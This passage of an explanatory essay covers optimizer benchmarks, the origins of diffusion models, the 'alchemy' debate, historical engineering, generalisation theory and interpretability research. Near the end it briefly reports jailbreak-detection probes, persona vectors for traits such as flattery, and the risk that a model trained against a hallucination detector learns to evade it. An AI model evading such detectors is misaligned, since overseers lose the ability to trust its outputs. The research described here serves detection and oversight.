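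Optimizers such as Adam have a similar record. AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, is still the usual choice, although many papers report that a newer optimizer trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that these gains often came from comparing the new optimizer with a badly tuned AdamW. Several papers had used the AdamW settings published with GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters.

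Wen and colleagues tuned 11 optimizers with equal care. They varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any value that noticeably improved the loss, and repeated the process until no change helped. They then calculated how many tokens AdamW would need to match the loss of each of the other optimizers. The best of these, including Muon and Soap, were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size the advantage no longer showed up in test scores. Comparing optimizers partway through training was also misleading, because their ranking could change as the learning rate fell.

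A later paper, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), disputes the second finding. In its experiments, Muon, Soap and a related method called Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers set the learning rate by µP and made weight decay proportional to 1/width, whereas Wen and colleagues had extrapolated their settings from smaller models with a fitted formula, which they checked at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW. The other optimizers in Wen and colleagues' study may therefore have been slightly mistuned at the largest size, the same fault they had found in other people's baselines. If so, a rule from theory recovered a gain that trial and error had almost led researchers to dismiss.

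Rivals to AdamW may also face a more basic disadvantage. The computer scientists Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht pointed out in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that practitioners adjust their architectures until gradient descent or Adam can train them. A better optimizer can therefore give worse results on those architectures.

Researchers would waste less effort on testing if they could predict which ideas would work, but experts in one study did slightly worse than chance. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two ways of making a model reason better, and asked 25 language-processing researchers which had scored higher. Five people judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority choice was right for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9 per cent.

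The experts judged only 45 pairs, so a true accuracy of 60 per cent could have produced a score this low by chance. The pairs were also chosen to be hard. Even so, picking the most accurate expert on each topic after the results were known raised the score only to 60 per cent. A language model trained on thousands of earlier results scored 64.4 per cent. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), which trains smaller models for the same task, also describes these outcomes as very hard to predict. As long as this is so, research groups have little choice but to run the experiments.

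### Diffusion models, which began in physics

The idea for image generators that work by removing noise came instead from the physics of systems that are not in equilibrium, such as a drop of ink spreading through water until no trace of its shape is left. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues introduced these generators in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015). They gradually destroyed pictures with noise in the same way and trained a network to reverse the process.

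At each step the original method shrinks the image slightly and adds a little noise:

x(new) = √(1 − b) × x(old) + √b × noise

If b is 0.01, then after 1,000 steps the original picture remains at only 0.7 per cent of its strength, and the rest is noise. Reversing the whole process at once would be extremely difficult. But when the steps are small, each backward step has the same bell-curve form as the forward one, so the network only has to learn the curve's centre and width. Physicists had also worked out how to relate a process run forwards to the same process run backwards, which gave Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues a quantity to train on.

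The theory specified what the network should learn and explained why running it repeatedly would produce a picture, but not why the pictures are new rather than copies of the training data. The pictures were not good until about 2020, when Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel got much better images, partly by dropping the weights that the theory gave to different noise levels. They dropped the weights because the images looked better without them. Yang Song and Stefano Ermon had meanwhile reached a similar method by another route, and a later paper by Song and colleagues showed how the two were related. *Beyond Equilibrium* (2025) argues that researchers should borrow more from this branch of physics when they build generative models of complex systems that change over time.

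### The charge of alchemy

In December 2017, Rahimi and Recht received an award at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference, for a paper they had written ten years earlier. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists had made useful discoveries that they couldn't explain. One of his examples was batch normalisation, for which the covariate-shift explanation was still widely accepted at the time.

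Yann LeCun called Ali Rahimi's charge insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that engineering has almost always come before the theory that explains it. The telescope preceded the theory of optics, the steam engine preceded thermodynamics and the aeroplane preceded the aerodynamics of flight. He wrote that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results, partly because nobody could prove that training them would work. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

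Rahimi wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, so that newcomers could learn what the experts knew. He wasn't asking people to stop using methods they couldn't explain. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he said he respected people who could build working systems by intuition, and that more mathematics for its own sake would not help. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, he and Recht explained that by rigour they mostly meant better experiments, of the kind a physicist would run to isolate a cause. The noise test that Santurkar and colleagues ran a few months later was very close to what they described. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* credits Rahimi's speech with prompting theoretical work on batch normalization.

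The addendum also corrected one of the speech's examples. Rahimi had described a network that stopped training after someone changed how a program rounded numbers, and presented it as a sign that gradient descent was fragile. A colleague traced the failure to an ordinary software bug. The new rounding had turned one of Adam's settings from 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero.

LeCun's historical claim also has exceptions. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic computer. Trial and error also has a poor record in cryptography. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a comment on the dispute, says cryptography resembled alchemy before Claude Shannon's theory of secrecy and the invention of public-key methods. Makers of codes could show that their own colleagues had failed to break one,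 but not whether an enemy could. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, takes nearly the opposite view to LeCun, writing that in traditional sciences reliable technology typically emerges from theoretical understanding. Steam and flight are good cases for comparing the two claims.

### Steam engines and boilers

LeCun is right that steam engines came before the theory that explained them. In 1824, more than a century after Thomas Newcomen's first engine, Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how efficient a heat engine could be. Most engineers ignored it, and thermodynamics took its modern form only around 1850. By then the best engines were about twenty times as efficient as Newcomen's.

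| Date | Engine | Approximate share of the fuel's energy turned into work |
|---|---|---|
| 1712 | Newcomen's engine | 0.5 per cent |
| 1770s | Newcomen's design, improved by John Smeaton | 1 per cent |
| Late 1770s | James Watt's engine | 2 to 3 per cent |
| 1830s and 1840s | Best pumping engines in Cornwall | 10 per cent |
| Around 1900 | Best engines using steam in three stages | 15 to 20 per cent |
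| Today | Best steam turbines in power stations | 45 per cent or more |

These early gains came from careful measurement as well as tinkering. Smeaton built a small test engine and changed one part at a time. Watt measured how much heat steam carries, which helped him see how much Newcomen's engine wasted by cooling its cylinder at every stroke. From 1811, mine owners in Cornwall had monthly reports published of the weight of water each of their pumping engines lifted per bushel of coal. The reports worked much like a benchmark, and engineers competed to improve their figures.

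Engineers then learned from thermodynamics how much further they could go. According to Carnot's principle in its modern form, no engine can turn more than 1 − T(cold)/T(hot) of its heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. With steam at 150°C and a condenser at 40°C, the limit is 26 per cent. Raising the steam to 600°C raises the limit to 64 per cent. An engineer who knows this can see that hotter steam is worth a great deal of effort, and that no refinement will get an engine using cooler steam past its limit. Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's theory when he designed his engine in the 1890s. His first design was unworkable and he spent years modifying it by trial, but in an 1897 test the engine reached an efficiency of about 26 per cent, well above that of the steam engines of the time.

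Understanding heat did much less to prevent boiler explosions. In 1865, some 15 years after physicists had worked out the laws of thermodynamics, an explosion on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* killed more than a thousand people. The relevant calculation was of the metal's strength. In a boiler with a radius of 0.6 metres and walls 10 millimetres thick, steam at seven times atmospheric pressure stresses the walls to about 42 megapascals. Sound wrought iron could withstand roughly 300. Boilers burst because of things this calculation leaves out, such as rust, poor riveting, plates that had overheated when the water ran low and tied-down safety valves.

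Experiments helped to identify these causes. In the 1830s, the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia deliberately burst boilers, with US government money, and found no support for popular theories such as the water turning into explosive hydrogen. An American law of 1852 required pressure tests and inspections for steamboats carrying passengers. Engineers in Manchester set up an inspection service soon afterwards, and insurers began inspecting the boilers they covered. In 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a code for building boilers, which states gradually made law. Explosions became rare as inspection, common standards and better steel spread. Engineers had to understand how boilers failed, which they learned mostly by testing them and examining the wreckage, but it took laws and inspectors to make owners act on it.

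### The Wright brothers' measurements

The Wright brothers are a good example for both sides. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published figures. One reason was a constant for air pressure that went back to the same John Smeaton who had tested steam engines. Engineers had used a value of 0.005 for over a century, but the Wrights' own flights suggested about 0.0033, so the old value overstated lift by about 50%.

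That winter they built a wind tunnel and tested more than 200 model wings. They designed a balance that compared the lift of each model with the force of the same wind on flat plates, so the result didn't depend on the doubtful constant or on the exact speed of the air. The tests showed that long, narrow wings gave more lift for their drag. Their 1902 glider had slightly more wing area than the last one, but its wings were 32 feet long and 5 feet from front to back, instead of 22 and 7. They made about a thousand glides that year, some of more than 600 feet, and flew with an engine in December 1903.

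In 1918, Ludwig Prandtl published the theory that explains the advantage of long wings. Air spills around the tips from the high pressure below to the low pressure above, and a short wing loses proportionally more lift this way. The Wrights had chosen the right shape 16 years earlier without knowing this, which supports LeCun. But they found it because they investigated why a glider had performed poorly and tested wing shapes against each other under controlled conditions, which is the sort of experiment Rahimi wanted more of.

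## Why models that could memorise their data produce something new

Classical statistics gave developers a reason not to build large networks. Suppose ten measurements lie close to a straight line. A line has two adjustable numbers and misses most of the points slightly. A polynomial with ten adjustable numbers can pass through every point, but usually only by swinging up and down between them, so it predicts new points badly. To avoid this problem, called overfitting, statisticians looked for a medium-sized model, big enough to fit the pattern but too small to fit the random errors in the measurements.

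In 1992 Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat applied this reasoning to neural networks and judged them "largely inadequate" for difficult problems in perception. They thought designers would have to build in the important properties by hand. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, says the three were completely wrong in hindsight. But their reasoning was standard, and researchers still disagree about where it failed.

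### Networks that fit random labels

Statistical learning theory turned the old advice into theorems. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the central theorem concerns capacity, or how flexibly a whole class of models can fit arbitrary data. If the capacity is small compared with the number of training examples, then every model in the class will very probably have about the same error on new data as on the training data, a property called uniform convergence. Large networks have far too much capacity by this measure to meet that condition, but in early 2016 many theorists hoped to show that the networks trained in practice were simple in some other sense. The blog post *The paper that killed deep learning theory* describes the mood as cautious optimism and says one experiment ended it.

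Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, randomly relabelled CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, so a frog might be labelled as a truck. They trained standard networks on these labels without changing any hyperparameters, and did the same with ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the percentage of images each network classified correctly.

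| Network and dataset | True labels: training images | True labels: new images | Random labels: training images | Random labels: new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR10 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network with three hidden layers, CIFAR10 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

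Random labels contain no pattern, so the networks could only memorise them, and on new images they did no better than guessing. Yet memorising took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise.

This made the standard bounds useless because most of them depend only on the type of network and the way it learns, which were the same in both runs. With random labels, the small Inception network's accuracy was 90 percentage points lower on new images than on the training images. A bound that holds for any data has to allow for that gap, so it must also allow a 90-point gap when the labels are true. One popular measure, Rademacher complexity, is how well a class of models can fit random labels, and these networks score close to the maximum.

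Developers also use regularisation, meaning methods such as weight decay that discourage a model from fitting accidental patterns in its training data. Regularisation helped, but it can't be the main reason large networks generalise. Inception V3 classified 77.84 per cent of new ImageNet photographs correctly with all the usual methods on and 59.80 per cent with all of them off, which is still about 600 times better than guessing. With two of the methods on, it still fitted 91 per cent of the random labels.

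Theorists responded by counting only the networks that training reaches, for example those whose weights stay near their starting values. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested bounds of this kind on networks that recognise handwritten digits. With ten times as much training data, the networks' error on new digits fell by almost two thirds, but the bounds grew nearly fivefold. The weights had moved further from their starting values, which the bounds counted as extra complexity. This problem was less severe when training used larger batches.

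Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that uniform convergence itself can fail. In the learning problems they constructed, each trained model is accurate on nearly all new data but wrong on almost all of some other training set that was just as likely to be drawn. A uniform convergence guarantee must hold for every model on the same training set, so these errors make it useless, even when it covers only the accurate models that gradient descent produces. The proof applies to a linear classifier and two kinds of very wide network, and it leaves open whether real networks behave the same way.

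A related puzzle is double descent, which Mikhail Belkin and colleagues made famous in 2019. As a model grows, its error on new data first falls and then rises, as classical statistics predicts. The error peaks when the model is just big enough to fit every training example, then falls again in larger models, sometimes below its earlier minimum. The usual explanation is that a model at the peak has few ways to fit the data, most of them irregular, while a larger model has many ways and training tends to find a smooth one. Jeffares and Van Der Schaar (2025), in *Position: Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that there is little evidence of double descent and several similar puzzles in real applications, so people who build models may rarely encounter it.

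### Whether a preference for simplicity is the answer

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that researchers never needed to rethink generalisation. He reproduces the main puzzles with much simpler models. One is a polynomial with terms up to the 150th power and a penalty that grows steeply with the power. When the data points lie on a straight line, it fits a straight line, because that has the lowest penalty. It uses the high powers only when the data cannot be fitted without them. It can also fit pure noise perfectly. Wilson concludes that a model can be as flexible as its designer likes, provided it is biased towards simple solutions among those that fit.

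He also points to an older kind of bound, which depends on the one model that training found instead of the whole class. With a small term left out, it is

error on new data ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here C is the compressed size of the trained model in bits, n is the number of training examples and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The compression scheme has to be fixed before anyone looks at the data.

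Suppose a network has a million weights of 32 bits each and is trained on the 50,000 CIFAR10 photographs, with δ at 5 per cent. Without compression, the second term is about 15, or 1,500 percentage points, so the bound guarantees nothing. If the network can be compressed to 10,000 bits, the term falls to 26 points. A network that has memorised random labels can't be compressed that far, because 50,000 random choices among ten classes take about 166,000 bits to record, which puts its term at 107 points or more. This bound distinguishes learning from memorising, which the older bounds could not do. Wilson cites a calculation for a network with millions of parameters that guarantees an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR10.

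Sterkenburg and colleagues think this leaves a gap. The classical theorems connect good generalisation to the simplicity of a class of models, without assuming that the world is simple. The newer accounts rely on a preference for simple individual models, and how simple a model is depends on the language used to describe it. A function that is short in one encoding can be long in another. The compression bound is true under any encoding, but it is tight only if the models that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen one. That is an assumption about the data, and it still needs justification even if it is called Occam's razor.

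Zhang and colleagues found that a common measure of a model's simplicity, the norm (overall size) of its weights, can fail to predict its error. When they preprocessed handwritten digits before fitting a simple model, the norm rose from about 220 to 390, which should have made the model worse, but its error halved from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent.

Wilson seems right that the older mathematics can certify that a trained network generalises, and that neural networks aren't the only models that behave this way. But a developer can calculate the certificate only after training, and it doesn't explain why the network is compressible. It also leaves unexplained why real photographs suit the functions that networks readily learn. Wilson suggests that natural data and the functions neural networks learn both tend to have short descriptions. He describes experiments in which researchers drew weights at random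 until a network fit the data. These networks generalised about as well as trained ones, so gradient descent may not be the reason networks generalise. He calls it an open question why larger networks seem to favour compressible solutions more strongly.

### A perfect image generator would only copy

For image generators, a preference among perfect fits can't be the answer, because there is only one perfect fit and it copies. A diffusion model's best estimate of a clean image is the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noise, weighted by how probable each is. During training, the only clean images are the training images x₁ to xₙ. For a noisy image X with noise of strength σ, the best possible estimate is therefore

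w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with each wᵢ proportional to exp(−|X − xᵢ|² / 2σ²)

Suppose the training set is two one-pixel images, one black (0) and one white (1). If the noisy pixel is 0.6 and the noise strength is 1, white gets a weight of 0.52 and the estimate is a mid-grey. At a noise strength of 0.2 the weight is 0.92, and at 0.1 it is above 0.999. Each step also moves the pixel closer to white, which raises white's weight further. By the end, the picture has become one of the two training images. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, conclude that any originality in a diffusion model's pictures must come from its failure to reach its training objective. This leaves the question of why it fails in such a useful way.

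Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, showed that whether a model memorises its training images depends on how many it has. They split face photographs into non-overlapping sets, trained one network on each, and had pairs of networks generate faces from the same starting noise. With up to 100 training images, each network reproduced faces from its own set. With 1,000, the generated faces resembled training faces with some parts distorted. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that were in neither set. Because the networks had no training images in common, this similarity showed that they had learned something about faces in general.

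Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute the models' ability to produce new images to a built-in tendency of the networks. When removing noise, the networks keep wave-like patterns that follow a picture's outlines and smooth areas. This suits photographs, but the networks did much worse when the researchers scrambled the pixels of every face photograph in the same way. On pictures of plain discs, which vary in only five ways, the networks still kept some unnecessary patterns and fell short of the best possible result.

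Kamb and Ganguli went further and predicted individual pictures. They studied convolutional networks, which estimate each pixel mainly from the patch of pixels around it and apply the same rule everywhere in the image. They worked out that the best possible estimate under these two constraints is the same weighted average as before, except that it compares patches instead of whole images. Each pixel's value moves towards that of the central pixel in whichever training patch best matches its surroundings. Different parts of the picture can draw on different training images, so the result is a mosaic of training patches.

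The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches measuring three pixels by three pixels. The finished picture can be any pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its patch. These patterns include stripes two pixels wide and a vast number of others that were not in the training data.

They then started the formula and the trained networks from the same noise and compared the resulting pictures. On four sets of small images, the median r² was roughly 0.9 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. They had to measure the patch size from the trained networks, but they didn't fit anything to the individual pictures. The formula also reproduced some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so each part of the picture develops into a leg or not without any information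 about how many legs are elsewhere.

Most modern image generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect one another. For a network with attention, the median match fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for a formula that only copies training images. The network often seemed to turn the predicted mosaic into a coherent object, and no theory yet explains how. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) calls the account a potential mechanism, which seems fair. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the account to models that use discrete values instead of continuous ones, and finds that copying returns as the patches approach the size of the whole image.

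Small patches can't be the only thing that prevents copying, because Kadkhodaie and colleagues also used convolutional networks, and theirs copied when trained on few images. Bonnaire and colleagues found in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) that the length of training also matters. Their networks began to produce good pictures after about the same amount of training, however many images they used. Copying began later, and the training time before it began grew in proportion to the number of images. If a network trained on 1,000 images starts copying after 20,000 steps, for example, one trained on 10,000 images should start after about 200,000. Stopping between the two times gives new pictures from a network that would have copied with more training. Above a certain number of images, which depends on the network, copying never begins.

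Bonnaire and colleagues explain the delay by the order in which networks learn. A network first learns the broad shape of the solution, which is much the same for any large sample of images. Much later, it learns the fine detail that would pull the process towards particular training images. This also helps to reconcile the other two results, because a network with plenty of data and limited training never gets close to the perfect fit.

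### Whether builders needed the answer

Developers scaled up generative models without waiting for these explanations. Diffusion models were producing good images by about 2020, three years before the first of these three results. A developer can test whether a network generalises by using data kept out of training, without knowing why it does. The puzzle is also less serious for language models. Olmo 3, for example, was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter, far more text than its weights could store. The classical theory probably did more harm than the lack of a better theory, because it gave researchers like Geman and his colleagues a respectable reason to give up on networks that later worked.

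Average performance is a poor guide to how often a model copies its training images, because copying can be rare. Kadkhodaie and colleagues cite several reports from 2023 of diffusion models reproducing their training images. If a developer generates a million pictures and finds no copies, the true rate could still be about three in a million. At that rate, a service that makes ten million pictures a day would produce about 30 copies daily. Artists whose work is in the training data, and the companies that used it, need to know which images are at risk. In theory, the risk should be greatest with small datasets and long training, and an image that appears many times in the data should be easier to copy than one that appears once. But the experiments used small pictures and small networks, and nobody can yet calculate how much data or training is safe for a commercial model.

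Even a complete theory would not settle what counts as a copy. In Kamb and Ganguli's mosaics, every pixel comes from some training image, though the whole picture may resemble none of them. Courts would have to decide whether that infringes an artist's rights, and they would need to know how the picture was made. The problem is more pressing for a hospital that wants to share artificial scans in place of its patients' real ones. It may have only a few hundred scans to train on, and Kadkhodaie's networks still reproduced their training images, or distorted versions of them, when trained on that few.

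## What looking inside trained models gives their builders

Kamb and Ganguli could predict an image generator's pictures because a convolutional network works under a few simple constraints. Nobody has found a similar formula for large language models, so researchers have to examine a model's internal signals to learn how it reaches an answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, an introduction for general readers, suggests that engineers could find the circuits responsible for faults such as dishonesty and redesign them. Developers have gained less so far, mainly better tests for new architectures, a repair to the attention layer and some ways of screening training data.

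### Finding a feature and changing it

Researchers run a model on many texts and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally. In a large model, each layer produces thousands of these numbers for every token. Researchers then look for a direction, a weighted sum of these numbers that is high when some property is present and low when it is absent.

The simplest method is to subtract the average activation on one kind of text from the average on another. Suppose a layer has only two signals, which average (3, 1) on polite text and (1, 2) on rude text. The difference is (2, −1). A new activation of (4, 1) scores 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7, and one of (1, 3) scores −1, so the first text is probably the polite one. A linear probe works the same way, except that training on labelled examples sets the weights.

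Probes find only what somebody thought to look for. Researchers built sparse autoencoders to find features without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites the activations x as a much longer list of features f, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = max(Wx + b, 0)

x̂ = Vf + c

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

One part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction and the other penalises active features, so the network learns to describe each token with only a few features. Researchers, or another AI model, then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and work out what that feature represents.

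A direction can accompany a behaviour without causing it, so the important test is to change the direction and see whether the behaviour changes. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got them all right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. They traced the fall to features for harm and refusal, which together reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent. This is strong evidence that the feature helps cause the wrong answers, though only for one simple kind of question.

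### A circuit that continues a pattern

The best-understood circuit in language models is the induction head, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2021. An attention head is one of several units in a transformer layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. It gives each token so far a score s and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + …)

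Suppose a story mentions Captain Orlova, and a page later the word "Captain" appears again. For simplicity, treat each word as one token. The circuit needs two heads in different layers. When the model processes "Orlova", the head in the earlier layer attends to the previous token and adds information to Orlova's signals that the word before it was "Captain". When "Captain" appears again, the induction head, in the later layer, gives a high score to any token whose signals show that it followed "Captain". The head then copies "Orlova" forward, raising its probability of coming next.

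Researchers can test this with a string of random tokens repeated twice. Memorised phrases can't help the model here, but a model with induction heads still predicts the second copy well. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson and colleagues also tracked how the circuit forms. Induction heads appeared during a short period early in training, when the models also became much better at using text from far back. Models with a single attention layer never showed this improvement, as expected if the circuit needs two. When the team altered the architecture so that a head had access to each token together with the one before it, the single-layer models improved too. Switching off induction heads in small models removed much of the ability to use earlier text. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the heads and the improvement appeared at the same time.

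### Recall tests for rivals to attention

Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because it compares each token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the comparisons. Designers have tried to replace it with layers that keep a fixed-size memory and update it with each token. For years these layers were worse at language, and it was hard to tell from the average loss what they were missing.

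In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2023), Dan Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used the induction head to find out what existing designs lacked. They tested small networks on two artificial tasks, continuing a pattern and recalling which value had followed a given key. Two designs, S4D and GSS, did badly, so the team built a layer called H3 with the missing abilities. One part remembers the previous token, as the first head in the circuit does, and another multiplies signals together to compare tokens. The table also gives each design's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) on web text.

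| Design | Pattern task, per cent correct | Recall task, per cent correct | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| GSS | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100 | 100 | 20.6 |

When they kept two ordinary attention layers and used H3 for the rest, perplexity fell to 19.6, better than the transformer's.

Simran Arora and colleagues followed this up in *Zoology* (2023), which compared attention with efficient alternatives on real text. They found that 82 per cent of the remaining gap came from tokens that a model could predict by recalling something earlier in the passage. A transformer with 70 million parameters recalled better than a model of another design with 1.4 billion. They also made a harder recall test, with many keys to look up in one passage, which designers have used widely since. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot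 used it as one of the tests for Kimi Linear, a model with one full attention layer for every three layers that need less computation. Moonshot reported that the design cut the memory needed for past tokens by up to 75 per cent and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context.

Interpretability was only partly responsible for this. Researchers had used recall tasks years before anyone described an induction head, and Moonshot's gains also depended on a lot of ordinary engineering. But Fu and colleagues took their pattern task directly from the work on induction heads. Testing a new layer in a tiny network also takes only minutes, and much less compute than training a language model to see whether the layer works.

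### Attention parked on the first token

The second discovery to influence design was that a model can depend on the first few tokens of a text even when their meaning hardly matters. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues wanted models to handle endless text by keeping only the most recent tokens in memory. With the last 1,024 tokens in memory, Llama 2's perplexity on a long book was 5,158, which means that it had practically stopped working. Keeping the book's first four tokens and the last 1,020 reduced perplexity to 5.40. When line breaks replaced those first four tokens, it was 5.60.

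This happens because a head's attention weights have to add up to 1, even when no token is relevant to the head. If three tokens all score 0, each gets a third of the weight, and the head brings in irrelevant information. Models learn to give the first token a high score instead. If it scores 5 and the other three score 0, it takes 98 per cent of the weight. Copying from the first token usually adds very little, so the head in effect does nothing. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks.

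One remedy is to let a head do nothing without a sink. OpenAI did this in gpt-oss, the open models it released in August 2025, by adding a learned number to the bottom of the fraction that sets the attention weights. The weights on real tokens can then add up to much less than 1. Zihan Qiu and colleagues at Alibaba instead added a gate after attention that multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1. Their paper, *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), compared about 30 variants. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the best gate reduced the share of attention going to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent. Perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76, a drop of about 0.045 in the loss, and the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, rose by two points. Training was also more stable, and the models performed better when the team extended them to longer texts. Alibaba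 then used the gate in Qwen3-Next.

The use of gates in attention did not simply follow from the discovery of sinks, since several groups had tried them for other reasons. In mid-2023, before Xiao and colleagues' paper, researchers at Qualcomm had already traced the extreme values that made models hard to compress to heads that training pushed toward doing nothing. Qiu and colleagues still needed to compare 30 variants to learn which gate worked best. Knowing about sinks helped them explain the improvement and gave other developers a reason to expect it in their own models.

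### Steering what training teaches

Developers can also use features to predict how a set of training data will change a model's character. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues had a model answer questions under instructions to show a trait, such as flattery, and again under instructions to avoid it. They subtracted the average activations to get a direction for the trait. They then compared the answers in a training set with the model's own answers to the same questions, and measured how much further along this direction the training answers lay. The larger the gap, the more of the trait the model showed after training. In a collection of real conversations, the method found problematic examples that a language model filter had missed.

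Researchers also tried adding the direction for an unwanted trait to the activations during training and removing it afterwards. Because the added direction already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it. The finished models picked up less of the trait and kept most of their general ability.

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, wants to make this routine. Its *Intentional Design* compares present training to a control system without feedback, in which developers see the result only after a long run. On The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, two Goodfire researchers discussed using the approach to reduce hallucinations, or confident false statements. In early 2026 the company reported a 58 per cent reduction for one open model, though part of that came from a detector that stayed attached while the model was in use. A model trained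 to lower a detector's reading may learn to evade the detector and keep hallucinating.

### Google DeepMind's disappointment

Computing a persona vector only requires subtracting one average from another. Sparse autoencoders were supposed to do more, and much of the field worked for about two years on improving them. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind checked whether they were useful for a practical task, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on different requests, using jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals) that were not in the training examples. They expected sparse autoencoders to do well because a detector that relies on a few meaningful features should be less easily misled by coincidences in the training data.

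Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector using a single feature from the autoencoder couldn't fit its training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also got worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder was probably discarding information that mattered. Its features helped the team notice that their harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as ending in brackets.

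Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had similar trouble in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), and found that simple methods could spot flaws in datasets about as well as sparse autoencoders could. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe being fooled several times by promising results that disappeared once they looked hard for a good alternative to compare with. Researchers who compared new optimizers with a badly tuned AdamW had made the same mistake. Sparse autoencoders have had some successes since, including in 2025, when OpenAI researchers used one to find a "toxic persona" feature that helped explain why training GPT-4o on bad advice in one subject made it hostile in others.

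Smith and colleagues stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders, and by December the whole team had changed direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move away from ambitious reverse engineering and towards problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well. It recommends that researchers choose a measurable task that stands in for the real problem, start with the simplest methods, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and invent something more complicated only when those fail. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, summarized him as thinking that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

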